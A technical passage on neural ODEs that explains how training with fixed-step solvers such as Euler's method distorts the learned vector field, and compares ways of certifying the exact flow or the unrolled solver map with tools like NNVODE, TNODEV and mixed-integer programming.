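where $f'$ is the Jacobian of $f$ and $f''$ holds its second derivatives. Dividing by $h$ gives

$$f_h = f + \tfrac{h}{2} f' f + \tfrac{h^2}{6}\big(f''(f,f) + f'f'f\big) + \cdots.$$

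The product $f'f$ is the acceleration of the true solution. Euler's method uses one rate of change for the whole step, so it reaches the correct endpoint only if that rate is the true solution's average rate over the step. The leading correction, $\tfrac{h}{2} f'f$, is roughly the difference between that average and the rate at the start. For $f(x) = -x$ and $h = 1$, the series for the slope is $-1 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{24} - \cdots$, which sums to $-0.632$ again.

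A solver of order $p$ has its first correction at $h^p$. The explicit midpoint method takes half an Euler step, then uses the rate found there for the full step. It has order 2, and its first correction is $h^2\big(\tfrac{1}{24} f''(f,f) + \tfrac16 f'f'f\big)$.

The series does not converge in general, so Zhu and colleagues cut it off after finitely many terms and prove that the trained field $f_\theta$ is close to what remains. Their bound on the distance to the true field is

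$$\|f_\theta(x) - f(x)\| \le c\,m\,h^p + \frac{e}{e-1}\,\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $m$ bounds the size of both fields, and the constant $c$ does not depend on $h$. The learning error $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest difference between the solver's output and the true solution near $x$, divided by the time between observations. The first term remains even when the fit is perfect ($\mathcal{L} = 0$).

The theorem explains the effect but gives no usable number for a particular network. $\mathcal{L}$ is a worst case over a neighbourhood that includes complex-valued states, whereas training measures only an average over data points. The theorem also requires both fields to be analytic, which rules out ReLU networks.

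The observations must also be close together relative to the size of the fields, or the data may not determine the trained field. In the decay example, two Euler steps of size 1/2 multiply the state by $(1 + a/2)^2$. This equals $e^{-1}$ for $a = -0.787$ and also for $a = -3.213$, where the state changes sign at each step. Both slopes have zero training loss, but their flows return 0.455 and 0.040. Zhu and colleagues give the same example in general form and conjecture that training tends to find the smoother solution without help.

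In their experiments the true equation was known, so they could compute $f_h$ (up to the cut-off) and compare it with the learned equation. They trained on a pendulum, a damped oscillator and the Lorenz system, which is chaotic and has three variables, and then solved the learned equations with very fine steps. The trajectories followed the inverse modified equation more closely than the true one. On the pendulum, the distance between the learned and true fields grew like $h^{1.01}$ for Euler's method and $h^{1.97}$ for the midpoint method, close to the predicted powers of 1 and 2.

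The correction can also change what kind of system the flow is. Suppose the data rotate around the origin by one radian per observation and keep their distance from it. In complex notation, one Euler step fits the data exactly if $1 + \lambda = e^{i}$, so the real part of the learned $\lambda$ is $\cos 1 - 1 \approx -0.46$. The trained Euler model keeps the distance constant. The flow of the learned field is damped and shrinks the distance to 63% of its previous value with each observation, leaving 1% after ten. A proof that all trajectories spiral into the origin would hold for this flow but not for the Euler model in use.

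Zhu and colleagues prove a general version for Hamiltonian systems, the energy-conserving equations that include the frictionless pendulum. The inverse modified equation is Hamiltonian if and only if the training solver is symplectic, meaning its steps preserve the geometric structure of such systems. No explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic.

### Changing the solver of a trained pendulum model

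Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks*, had already seen the effect in a simple experiment with a pendulum that starts at rest at an angle of 135 degrees. They modelled the vector field with a tanh network of 50 hidden units and trained it to predict the next observation in one step of Euler's method, the midpoint method or RK4. Then they changed the step size or the solver without retraining.

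If a model approximates a differential equation, a smaller step should not make it worse. Halving the step improved Euler's method on the true pendulum equation, but it made the Euler-trained network worse and moved its trajectory far from the true one. In a plot of error against step size, the network's error has a deep dip at the training step, where the network is much more accurate than would be expected of Euler's method. It loses that accuracy at smaller and larger steps.

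The midpoint and RK4 models had no such dip, and their solvers were also interchangeable. With RK4, the midpoint-trained field was orders of magnitude more accurate at steps more than twice the training step. The Euler-trained field did worse with either of the better solvers at every step size, including its training step.

Queiruga and colleagues conclude that models built on Euler's method, including ResNets, are good discrete models but not approximations of continuous ones, and that higher-order solvers fix this. The first claim fits the later theory well, but the second is probably too strong, because the theory has a correction for every order, and a higher order only makes it smaller. In the pendulum experiment, the optimizer also left some error, and a correction smaller than that error would not show up as a dip. At larger steps, the correction would be visible. For the decay data,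 two midpoint steps of size 1/2 fit perfectly with slope $-1.077$, whose flow returns 0.341 instead of 0.368. This is closer than the 0.455 that results from fitting with two Euler steps, but the error would still matter for a certificate with a tight margin.

### Classifiers and the critical step size

The analysis by Zhu and colleagues does not cover adaptive solvers. As they point out, it also does not apply to classifiers, because nobody knows a true differential equation behind the labels of photographs, and there may not be one. The evidence on classifiers comes from experiments.

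Ott and colleagues used four classification tasks. Two are the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. In the third, the points lie on three concentric spheres, and the inner and outer spheres belong to the same class. They designed the fourth so that a differential equation produces the labels. A particle with friction rolls through a landscape with three valleys, and its class is the valley where it comes to rest.

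For each task they trained models with a range of step sizes, using Euler's method or RK4. They tested each model at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its training step size, and also tested the Euler-trained models with the midpoint method and RK4. The results are averages over five runs, chosen from those in which training succeeded.

When models were tested at the step size used in training, accuracy did not clearly depend on that step size for any of the tasks, so an ordinary test score does not reveal whether a model depends on its solver. Models trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a different solver, even though its numerical error was equal or smaller. On the particle task, solver trajectories crossed at a training step of 1/8, which exact solutions cannot do, and were smooth at 1/256.

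When the training step size was below a critical value, the choice of test solver did not matter, as long as it was at least as accurate as the training solver. RK4 also had a critical step size, but it was larger than that of Euler's method. The threshold also depends on the task, and a step count that is safe for MNIST may be far too small for a problem that looks simpler. For Euler's method, the threshold lay between 9 and 16 evaluations of the vector field per training iteration on MNIST, between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10, between 33 and 65 on the particle task, and between 65 and 129 on the two-dimensional spheres.

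To avoid a search over step sizes, Ott and colleagues adapt the step during training. Every 50 iterations, the algorithm compares accuracy on one batch under the training solver and a more accurate solver. If accuracy is clearly lower with the more accurate solver, the algorithm shrinks the step and continues training so that the vector field can recover. Otherwise it enlarges the step a little. On MNIST, this method reached 95.6% accuracy with an average of 9.8 evaluations per iteration, compared with 96.5% for the best model from the grid search that passed the same check. On CIFAR-10 the two were about equal, at 55.0% and 54.7%.

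The step size keeps oscillating under this rule because the algorithm enlarges it until the vector field starts to adapt to the solver, and only then reduces it. Training can end when the step size is too large, so the finished model needs to be checked separately. Ott and colleagues saw the same transition with adaptive solvers, where the tolerance takes the place of the step size, but their algorithm does not cover that case.

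### Densities that do not add up to one

Some neural ODEs, called continuous normalizing flows, output a probability density. They draw a point from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and move it along the ODE to produce a sample. By a theorem about the exact flow, the log-density along the path changes at a rate of minus the trace of the Jacobian of $f$, so the model can compute each sample's density.

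The fitted decay model shows how the formula fails for a solver. Its single Euler step shrinks every interval to 0.368 of its length, so the log-density of the samples rises by 1. The trace of the learned field is $-0.632$, so the formula gives a rise of only 0.632. The computed density then integrates to $e^{0.632 - 1} \approx 0.69$ instead of 1. A likelihood computed this way is not the likelihood of the solver's samples, and a certificate for one would not cover the other.

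Biloš, Sommer and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural Flows* that fixed-step solvers made training faster than adaptive ones in their synthetic experiments, but that a fixed step does not guarantee an invertible map, which density estimation needs. They propose replacing the solver with a neural flow, a network $F(t, u)$ that returns the state at time $t$ directly. Its design guarantees that $F(0, u) = u$ and that $F(t, \cdot)$ is invertible at every $t$. A smooth function with these two properties is the exact flow of some differential equation.

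One experiment compared continuous normalizing flows with neural flows built from coupling layers, which change some coordinates by a simple formula that depends on the others. Both modeled the locations of bike rentals, Covid cases and earthquakes. In the versions that also take past events into account, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 2.371 with continuous normalizing flows to 2.330 with neural flows on bike rentals, from 1.973 to 1.926 on Covid cases, and from 1.668 to 1.457 on earthquakes. The neural flows were also more than ten times faster.

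The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing solver error, since the two kinds of model have different architectures and the neural flows needed more parameters. Neural flows are appealing for certification because the network is itself the flow, which leaves only one map to certify. However, one cannot generally write down the neural flow of a given vector field, so this is an option for new models and does not help with an existing neural ODE.

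### Training without a solver

Another way to keep solver error out of the vector field is to train the field directly, without running a solver during training. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* proposes velocity matching for data made up of observed trajectories. The method joins consecutive observations by straight lines, picks a random point on a line, and trains the network to output the slope of that line at that point.

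On the decay data with interval 1, velocity matching fits a slope of $-0.863$, and the flow of that field returns 0.42. This is closer to the true value of 0.368 than the 0.531 returned by the flow of the field trained with one Euler step, but still not close. With observations every 0.1, the slopes are $-0.998$ for velocity matching and $-0.952$ for Euler, against a true value of $-1$. Velocity matching is more accurate because, as the paper proves, its loss approximates the ideal loss on velocities with an error of order $h^2$, where $h$ is the time between observations, while one-step Euler training only reaches order $h$.

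The paper also proves what it calls continuous-time approximation. For any sufficiently smooth true field $f$, Runge–Kutta solver of order $p$, and accuracy $\epsilon > 0$, there are a network $\hat f$ and a step size $\Delta t^*$ such that the solver, applied to $\hat f$ with any step up to $\Delta t^*$, stays within $\epsilon$ of the true trajectory at every step. A network that approximates both $f$ and its Jacobian keeps the learned flow close to the true trajectory, and a small enough step keeps the numerical error small. For such a network, the solver maps for any two of these step sizes differ by at most $2\epsilon$, and each is within $2\epsilon$ of the learned flow.

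The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training finds one. Because $\Delta t^*$ depends on the network, the theorem also gives no step size for a model already trained.

The experiments tested the property directly on a rotating rigid body, an oscillator that settles into a stable cycle, and a self-propelled particle in a landscape of wells. The baselines fitted Euler trajectories, with lengths ranging from one step to a schedule that grew to 50 steps. After training, each model ran with Euler's method, Heun's method and RK4 at step sizes from $10^{-4}$ to well above the training step size. The baseline models were accurate only with Euler's method at the training step size, and longer training trajectories did not change this. The error of the velocity-matching models followed that of the true vector field under the same solver, then levelled off at a value that did not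 depend on the solver.

Every baseline used Euler's method, so the experiment does not show how velocity matching compares with training through RK4, which did well on the pendulum. Velocity matching also needs observations along the trajectory. An image classifier has only an input and a label, so there are no velocities to match.

On the Lorenz system, the Euler-trained fields were qualitatively wrong. The true equation has two equilibria that nearby states slowly spiral away from. As the training step grew, the Euler-trained fields developed an inward spiral at one of them, and trajectories collapsed onto it. The matching rule from the rotation example predicts this. With the usual parameters, the relevant eigenvalues of the true Jacobian are about $0.09 \pm 10.2i$, and a perfect Euler fit at step 0.02 changes the real part to $-0.94$. A verifier could correctly prove that the learned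 flow is stable there, even though the true system and the trained Euler model are both unstable.

Other recent work also suggests that trained models depend on their solver. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* reports that Lu and Tsai (2026) trace too much or too little damping in learned equations to the stability region of the training solver. It also reports that Farenga and colleagues (2025) prove an approximation result for a related class of models, and that this result also requires a small enough time step.

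### A test by step refinement

These experiments suggest a low-compute test for a trained neural ODE. With the weights and inputs fixed, the model is run again with half the step size, and then with a different solver of equal or higher order. If the outputs barely change, the solver map is probably close to the flow. Zhu and colleagues mention a convergence test of this kind by Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2022) for choosing the training solver.

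Comparing the outputs of two solvers is better than comparing their accuracy. A model can have the same accuracy under both solvers but misclassify different images. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in $x(T)$ that are too small to alter the winning class. For a certificate, the largest change in the output over the test inputs should be small compared with the margin by which the property holds.

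One halving of the step size is not enough. For a solver of order $p$, successive halvings should shrink the change in the output by a factor of about $2^p$ once the steps are small. In the decay example, the changes between 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 Euler steps are 0.100, 0.035, 0.015 and 0.007, so the factor approaches 2. Dividing the last change by $2^p - 1$ estimates the remaining error. Here the estimate is 0.007, which puts the flow's output at about 0.532, almost exactly the true value. The first change of 0.100 already shows that the trained model and its flow are different functions.

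A model can pass and still be far from its exact flow. One example is $dx/dt = 1 - \cos(8\pi t)$, solved from time 0 to 1. The right-hand side is zero whenever $t$ is a multiple of 1/4, so Euler's method with one, two or four steps leaves the state unchanged, as do the midpoint method with one or two steps and RK4 with one step. All six runs agree, but the exact flow moves the state by 1. Eight Euler steps would reveal the problem. A trained network is unlikely to oscillate in exactly this way, but the training loss doesn't rule it out, because it depends only on the points where the solver evaluates the field.

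The test also covers only the sampled inputs, and the gap between solver and flow may be largest at an input outside the sample. Covering the untested inputs requires a proved error bound.

Passing also does not show that the model has found the true equation. In the particle task of Ott and colleagues, the true field has a point of attraction for each class, but the trained field has none and pushes the classes into different regions. Conversely, a model with a very accurate vector field can fail if the system is chaotic and $T$ is long, because any two solvers will eventually disagree. That failure is still informative, because a certificate for the flow does not transfer to the solver in that case either.

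### A certificate for a function nobody evaluated

If a model fails the test, all measurements of it describe the solver map. Training reduced that map's loss, and the developers measured that map's accuracy on the test set. The exact flow of the same weights is a different function, and no one has checked whether it does the task.

Suppose the decay model feeds a classifier that returns "low" for outputs below 0.45 and "high" otherwise. For starting states from 0.9 to 1.1, the flow gives outputs from 0.478 to 0.585, so a verifier that is sound for the flow can prove that the classifier returns "high" for all of these inputs. The proof is valid for the flow, but its conclusion is false for the deployed model, whose single Euler step gives outputs from 0.331 to 0.405 and therefore "low" for every input.

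A verifier for the flow can also make the harmless error of rejecting a model that is safe in use. It would do so here, because the deployed model keeps its output below 0.41 on these inputs but the flow does not.

A finer solver at deployment would bring the running model closer to the certified flow, but it would also undo the cancellation that made the model accurate, as the sharp drops in accuracy in Ott and colleagues' experiments show. The developers can instead retrain with smaller steps until the model passes, or keep the model and certify the solver map they trained.

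## Certifying the exact flow

A computer cannot evaluate the exact flow of a nonlinear network, but it can prove that the flow's output lies inside a given box. The standard technique, validated integration, moves forward in time steps like an ordinary solver, but each step takes a set of states and returns a set that provably contains every true solution starting from them.

### One validated step

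Take a box $X_0$ of possible states at the start of a step of size $h$, and a vector field $f$ that does not depend on time. The verifier first needs a box $B$ that contains the solutions during the whole step. It guesses one and checks whether

$$X_0 + [0,h]\cdot f(B) \subseteq B,$$

where $f(B)$ stands for a box that contains every value of $f$ on $B$. The left-hand side covers every state that a path can reach from $X_0$ within time $h$ if it moves only at rates that occur in $B$. If the inclusion holds and $f$ has a Lipschitz constant on $B$, Picard's argument shows that every solution exists for the whole step and stays in $B$. If the inclusion fails, the verifier tries a larger box or a shorter step.

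Next comes a Taylor expansion of the true solution:

$$x(h) = x(0) + h\,x'(0) + \cdots + \frac{h^p}{p!}\,x^{(p)}(0) + \frac{h^{p+1}}{(p+1)!}\,x^{(p+1)}(\xi).$$

Differentiating $x' = f(x)$ repeatedly gives each higher derivative as a formula in the state, starting with $x'' = f'(x)f(x)$. The verifier can therefore evaluate the terms up to $h^p$ over $X_0$. The last term, the remainder, depends on the state at an unknown time $\xi$ within the step, and in several dimensions each component has its own $\xi$. All of these states lie in $B$, so evaluating the remainder's formula over all of $B$ bounds it. Adding this bound to the other terms gives the enclosure. The verifier rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

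Here is one step with $p = 1$ for $dx/dt = -x$, from $X_0 = [0.9, 1.1]$ with $h = 0.1$:

1. Guess $B = [0.9, 1.1]$. The rates lie in $[-1.1, -0.9]$, so the left-hand side of the test is $[0.79, 1.1]$, which is not inside $B$. Use it as the next guess. With $B = [0.79, 1.1]$ the left-hand side is again $[0.79, 1.1]$, and the test succeeds.
2. The Taylor terms are $x + h f(x) = 0.9x$, which gives $[0.81, 0.99]$.
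3. Since $x'' = x$, the remainder lies in $\tfrac{0.1^2}{2}\cdot[0.79, 1.1] = [0.00395, 0.0055]$.
4. The sum is $[0.81395, 0.9955]$.

The true outputs fill the interval from 0.81435 to 0.99532, so the enclosure extends less than 0.0005 beyond them at each end. With $p = 2$ the total excess width falls from 0.00058 to 0.00008.

An ordinary Euler step stops after the second item and drops the remainder. Its box $[0.81, 0.99]$ is correct for the solver but misses every true output above 0.99. After ten steps, the validated enclosure is $[0.3294, 0.4054]$, which contains the true outputs, from 0.3311 to 0.4047. Ten Euler steps give $[0.3138, 0.3835]$, which misses 29% of the true interval.

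The test for $B$ also prevents steps that are much too long. For $dx/dt = -10x$ from the same starting box, a $B$ can pass only if $h$ is below 0.1, so a validated integrator would reject the step size of 0.25 at which Euler's method diverges. For $dx/dt = x^2$ from $x(0) = 1$, whose solution goes to infinity at $t = 1$, the first step can be at most 1/4. Later steps have to be shorter, and no sequence of them reaches $t = 1$. Euler's method with $h = 0.5$ returns 2.625 at $t = 1$, although no solution exists there.

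### Keeping the enclosure tight

A valid enclosure can still be too wide to prove anything. In the second item above, the verifier simplified $x + h f(x)$ to $0.9x$ before evaluating it. Evaluating the two terms separately would give $[0.9, 1.1] + 0.1\cdot[-1.1, -0.9] = [0.79, 1.01]$, because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as independent. Ten such steps would widen the box from 0.2 to about 0.52, even before adding remainders, while the true width shrinks to 0.07.

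In two or more dimensions, the shape of the set causes a similar loss, called the wrapping effect. When the flow rotates a square, the verifier has to enclose it in a larger upright box, and the next step rotates that larger box. Over one full turn, the side of the box grows by a factor that approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the steps get smaller, although the true set never changes size.

Validated integrators limit the wrapping effect by using shapes other than boxes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, and a linear map turns it into another zonotope without adding any overestimation. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the error. Both shapes require more computation than boxes, and the amount grows with the number of dimensions.

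### NNVODE

The tool NNVODE passes an input set through a model layer by layer. For a nonlinear ODE it calls CORA, a reachability library based on zonotopes. Like the step above, CORA truncates and then adds a bound on the resulting error, but it truncates the vector field, replacing it with a simpler one near the current set. The result encloses the exact flow, either at the final time or over the whole interval from 0 to $T$.

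For a linear ODE, NNVODE uses the matrix exponential and star sets. Star sets are linear images of polytopes, so their images under a linear flow can be computed exactly. The method comes from Bak and Duggirala (2017) on "simulation-equivalent" reachability, which covers only the states at the grid times of a fixed-step simulation, so the times in between need a separate argument.

Certifying a nonlinear neural ODE takes far more computation than certifying a linear one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues certified all 50 test images for a digit classifier whose linear ODE has 1,690 state variables, at about three minutes per image. The largest nonlinear system in their comparison of tools, a cart that balances a pole, has only 12 state variables. NNVODE took 835 seconds to enclose two seconds of its motion, from starting ranges only about 0.0002 wide. On a damped oscillator, adding two state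 dimensions raised the fastest zonotope method's time from 34 to 441 seconds, and the three other methods hit the two-hour limit.

The performance of other tools for the exact flow varied by system. JuliaReach enclosed the same two seconds of cart motion in 36 seconds, while Flow*, which uses Taylor models, timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they are not experts on every tool and tried only three to five settings for each, so the ranking of the tools is less reliable than the broader finding that nonlinear flow verification works for about a dozen dimensions in these experiments.

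### TNODEV

TNODEV (June 2026) gives up some tightness for speed. Its main method, from *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), represents every set as a box and follows only the box's lower corner $\underline{x}$ and upper corner $\overline{x}$.

The method first obtains an enclosure of all states between times 0 and $T$ from CORA, and bounds the Jacobian of $f$ over that enclosure. The signs of the Jacobian's entries determine which corner to use. If raising $x_2$ speeds up $x_1$, the slowest possible $x_1$ goes with the lowest $x_2$; if raising $x_2$ slows $x_1$ down, it goes with the highest. If the sign changes within the enclosure, a correction term keeps the bound valid and makes it looser. The result is a function $g$ of both corners, with $g(x, x) = f(x)$, and a differential equation with twice as many variables, the embedding system:

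$$\frac{d\underline{x}}{dt} = g(\underline{x}, \overline{x}), \qquad \frac{d\overline{x}}{dt} = g(\overline{x}, \underline{x}).$$

The exact solution of this system from the two corners of $X_{\text{in}}$ gives a box that contains the reachable set at time $T$.

For the rotating field $f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2, x_1)$, the lower bound on $x_1$ changes at rate $-\overline{x}_2$ and the upper bound at rate $-\underline{x}_2$, so the width in $x_1$ grows at a rate equal to the width in $x_2$, and vice versa. If the widths start equal, they grow like $e^t$, by a factor of 535 over a full turn, as with the repeated boxes above. Sayed and colleagues measured this kind of loss on a two-dimensional nonlinear spiral and compared it with a five-dimensional fixed-point attractor, whose reachable set is closer to a box. Their comparison also included CORA and NNV 2.0, the successor that incorporates NNVODE.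 The width in the table is the side of a cube with the same volume as the enclosure.

| System | Tool | Width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, 2 dimensions | TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 |
| | NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 |
| | CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 |
| Attractor, 5 dimensions | TNODEV | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| | NNV 2.0 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| | CORA | 0.022 | 12.34 |

The TNODEV times are too short to include a CORA run at the settings that took 25 and 12 seconds. The paper does not explain this, but the first enclosure only has to bound the Jacobian, so a much coarser one would be enough.

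Speed matters because when a box is too loose to prove the property, TNODEV cuts the input set in two and tries each half again. For the 12-dimensional cart and pole, it proved safety in 56 seconds with 32 pieces by cutting along the most sensitive dimension. Always cutting along the widest dimension took 1,019 pieces.

The digit classifiers were too large for the embedding system, which certified no image within the time limit when Sayed and colleagues let all 784 pixels vary. They therefore switched to the matrix exponential for these models. With a perturbation of 0.5/255, they certified 29 of 50 images on the classifier with 676 ODE states and 30 of 50 on the one with 1,690, while NNV 2.0 certified 49 and 50. At 1/255, TNODEV certified one image on each, whereas Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had certified 96% and 100%. Both tools certify the same flow, but TNODEV's boxes lose too much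 precision through these linear maps.

### An ordinary solver inside a flow verifier

The proof behind TNODEV's main method requires the exact solution of the embedding system, but the tool computes an approximate one. Sayed and colleagues write that they solve the system once "with a numerical ODE solver". The paper names neither the solver nor its tolerance, and it does not describe widening the box to cover the integration error, though the released code might do so.

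The decay equation $dx/dt = -x$ shows how solver error could lead to a false proof. With one state variable there are no other components to bound, so the two corners follow $d\underline{x}/dt = -\underline{x}$ and $d\overline{x}/dt = -\overline{x}$. The exact solutions from 0.9 and 1.1 give the endpoints of the reachable set, but ten Euler steps give $[0.3138, 0.3835]$, the same box that missed 29% of the true outputs. A tool that used this box would report the property "the output is at most 0.39" as proved, although every start above about 1.06 violates it.

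A good solver with a strict tolerance makes a far smaller error than ten Euler steps. On most nonlinear systems the mixed-monotonicity box is also wider than the reachable set, and the extra width may cover the solver's error. TNODEV's published verdicts are therefore probably right. But the paper claims that TNODEV is a sound formal verifier, and soundness requires a bound on the solver's error, which nobody has given.

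Repairing this should take fairly little computation. The embedding system starts from a single point, so a validated integrator has to enclose only one trajectory, and wrapping adds much less error when the set is nearly a point. The tool could then use the lower end of the enclosure as $\underline{x}$ and the upper end as $\overline{x}$. The matrix-exponential method for linear ODEs does not have this gap. It takes no time steps, and Sayed and colleagues prove that its box contains the reachable set of the exact flow.

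Before trying to prove a property, TNODEV simulates trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the input set. If one of them ends in an unsafe state, the tool stops and reports the property as false. Sayed and colleagues call this verdict conclusive because it comes with an explicit counterexample, but for the exact flow it is conclusive only if the violation is larger than the solver's error. For example, the exact flow of the decay equation takes a starting state of 1 to 0.368, which satisfies "the output is at least 0.36". Ten Euler steps return 0.349, which would produce a false alarm. Validated integration from the suspect starting state would settle such cases. For a deployed model that runs the same solver with the same settings, the simulated counterexample would be conclusive.

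### Stochastic Lagrangian reachability

An earlier method relies more on ordinary solvers, and its guarantee is statistical. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, start from a ball of inputs and look for a ball, or more generally an ellipsoid, that contains all the outputs. Its centre is the output for the central input, so only the radius has to be found. The radius must be at least the distance from the centre to the farthest output. Because a flow maps boundaries to boundaries, the search for that output can be limited to the surface of the input ball.

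The algorithm samples random starting states on this surface and improves them by gradient descent. Let $\bar d$ be the largest distance found so far, $d$ the distance for one sampled start, and $\lambda$ a bound on how much the flow stretches distances near that start. For a chosen factor $\mu$ slightly above 1, every start within

$$r = \frac{\mu \bar d - d}{\lambda}$$

of the sample ends at most $\mu\bar d$ from the centre. Each sample therefore rules out a patch of the surface. Sampling continues until the patches cover the worst start with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, and the output set with radius $\mu \bar d$ is then correct with that confidence.

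Interval arithmetic supplies $\lambda$, but a numerical solver supplies the centre and all the distances. Errors in the gradients don't affect the guarantee, because gradient descent is used only to choose where to search. Errors in the distances can make the radius too small. If the solver is off by at most $\epsilon$ on every sampled trajectory, then by the triangle inequality the true outputs from a patch can lie up to $\mu\bar d + \epsilon$ from the computed centre. Adding $\epsilon$ to the radius would cover this error, but the paper includes no such term and defines its guarantee by the exact flow. Taking more samples doesn't correct the error, since $\gamma$ measures only the chance that the sampling missed the worst start.

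Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is partly statistical, and their bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. They argue that deterministic tools were impractical for neural ODEs because of wrapping, though NNVODE has since weakened that argument for small systems. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) presents the follow-up tool as conservative "up to a desired probability". The tool also replaces the interval bound on $\lambda$ with a statistical one, according to *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to bound the states a learned controller visits. On the cart and pole, GoTube took 3,066 seconds to cover two seconds of motion, compared with 835 seconds for NNVODE. Sayed and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for runtime monitoring but unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

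### The case for certifying the flow

A flow certificate depends only on the vector field, the input set and the final time, so it stays valid when an engineer changes the solver, loosens the tolerance or moves the model to different hardware. Any of these changes may invalidate a certificate for one solver map.

The exact flow is also the natural thing to certify when safety has to hold at every moment. The box $B$ contains the solution throughout a validated step, so the boxes together enclose the whole trajectory. The cart that crosses an unsafe zone between 0.4 and 0.6 at constant speed was safe at every Euler grid point. But a validated step of size 1 needs a $B$ that contains every position from 0 to 1, so the verifier cannot certify the cart as safe.

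The case for certifying the exact flow is strongest when the neural ODE models a physical process. In the cruise-control example of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, a neural ODE describes how two cars move, and a separate network controls the rear car every 0.1 seconds. The deployed software is the controller, and the real cars do not run an ODE solver, so a proof about a solver applied to the car model would include numerical errors that do not occur on the road. NNVODE proved that the rear car keeps its distance under two learned models, taking 0.86 seconds for the linear one and about 17 minutes for the nonlinear one. How far these proofs apply to a real car depends on how accurately the learned equation describes its motion, and training with coarse steps can distort that equation.

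### The case against certifying the flow

A certificate for the exact flow does not directly cover the deployed computation. This matters most for classifiers, because they do not model a physical process. If a digit classifier runs a solver, certifying 50 of 50 images for the flow does not certify any of them for the program until someone also bounds the solver's error.

The digit classifiers above can be an exception because their ODE is linear. A developer could precompute the matrix exponential and apply it directly at deployment. The program would then compute the exact flow up to rounding, and the certificate would cover the deployed function. Nonlinear models do not have this option.

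In a controlled system, some variables can follow the exact flow while a solver computes others. Of the 12 variables in the cart-and-pole system, four describe the cart and the pole, which move in continuous time, and eight are the internal state of a controller that is itself a neural ODE. In a real machine, a digital controller would compute those eight with a solver, and the solver's errors would feed back into the force on the cart. A certificate for the exact flow of all 12 variables assumes that the controller also runs in continuous time.

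## Certifying a fixed-step solver

If the cart's controller runs a fixed-step solver, its program performs the same sequence of operations for every input. It repeatedly evaluates the network $f$ and takes a weighted sum. A verifier for ordinary neural networks can certify this program directly, without needing a bound on the solver's error. Zeqiri and colleagues mention this case only in passing, because a neural ODE with a fixed step size unrolls into a conventional feed-forward network.

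### Unrolling the solver

An explicit Runge–Kutta method with $s$ stages computes one step as

$$k_i = f\Big(x_n + h\sum_{j<i} a_{ij}k_j,\; t_n + c_i h\Big), \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h\sum_{i=1}^{s} b_i k_i,$$

where $a_{ij}$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the method's coefficients. Each stage applies $f$ to a linear combination of vectors that the solver already has. Writing out all $N$ steps gives a network with $N \times s$ copies of $f$, all with the same weights, and linear combinations between them. (With one Euler step of size 1, this is the residual block.) The times $t_n + c_i h$ are the same for every input, so if $f$ depends on time, the verifier can treat the time as a constant in each copy. It could not do this if the step sizes depended on the input.

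Suppose $f$ has one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, each computing $\max(z, 0)$ for its input $z$. RK4 with 20 steps evaluates $f$ 80 times, so the unrolled network has 5,120 ReLUs in 80 successive layers. The copies of $f$ share weights, which saves memory but little verification work, because each copy receives a different set of states and needs its own bounds.

Implicit methods are harder to certify because each step solves an equation. A constraint-based verifier can include $x_{n+1} = x_n + h f(x_{n+1})$ as a constraint, but it then certifies the exact solution of that equation, whereas the program stops after finitely many iterations. If the number of iterations is fixed, the verifier can unroll them too.

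### Exact verification

When $f$ is a ReLU network, the solver map is piecewise linear because it consists only of ReLUs and linear operations, but the exact flow usually is not. For example, with $f(x) = -1 - \max(x,0)$ and $T = 1$, the exact flow takes a starting state $u$ between 0 and $e-1$ to $\ln(1+u) - 1$. Two Euler steps of size 1/2 give $u/2 - 1$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, and $u/4 - 3/4$ for $u$ above 1.

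This makes complete verification possible, meaning that the verifier eventually either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Take the property "the output is at most 0.1" for starting states $u$ from 0 to 3. The first ReLU receives $u$, which is never negative, so it passes its input through unchanged. The second receives $x_1 = (u-1)/2$, which ranges from $-0.5$ to 1, so there are two cases. If $x_1$ is negative, the output is below $-0.5$. Otherwise the output is at most 0, which it reaches at $u = 3$. The property therefore holds for the solver but not for the flow, which takes 3 to about 0.47.

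Mixed-integer programming, which is optimization with some variables restricted to whole numbers, automates this case analysis. Let a ReLU have input $z$ between $\underline{z} < 0$ and $\overline{z} > 0$, and output $y$. The encoding adds a variable $\delta$ that is 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z - \underline{z}\,(1-\delta), \qquad y \le \overline{z}\,\delta.$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $y = z$, and $\delta = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Everything else in the unrolled solver is linear, so an optimizer can find the largest value of any linear function of the output. If that value exceeds the limit, the optimizer returns a starting state on which the solver violates the property. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no $\delta$, so tight bounds on the inputs make the problem smaller.

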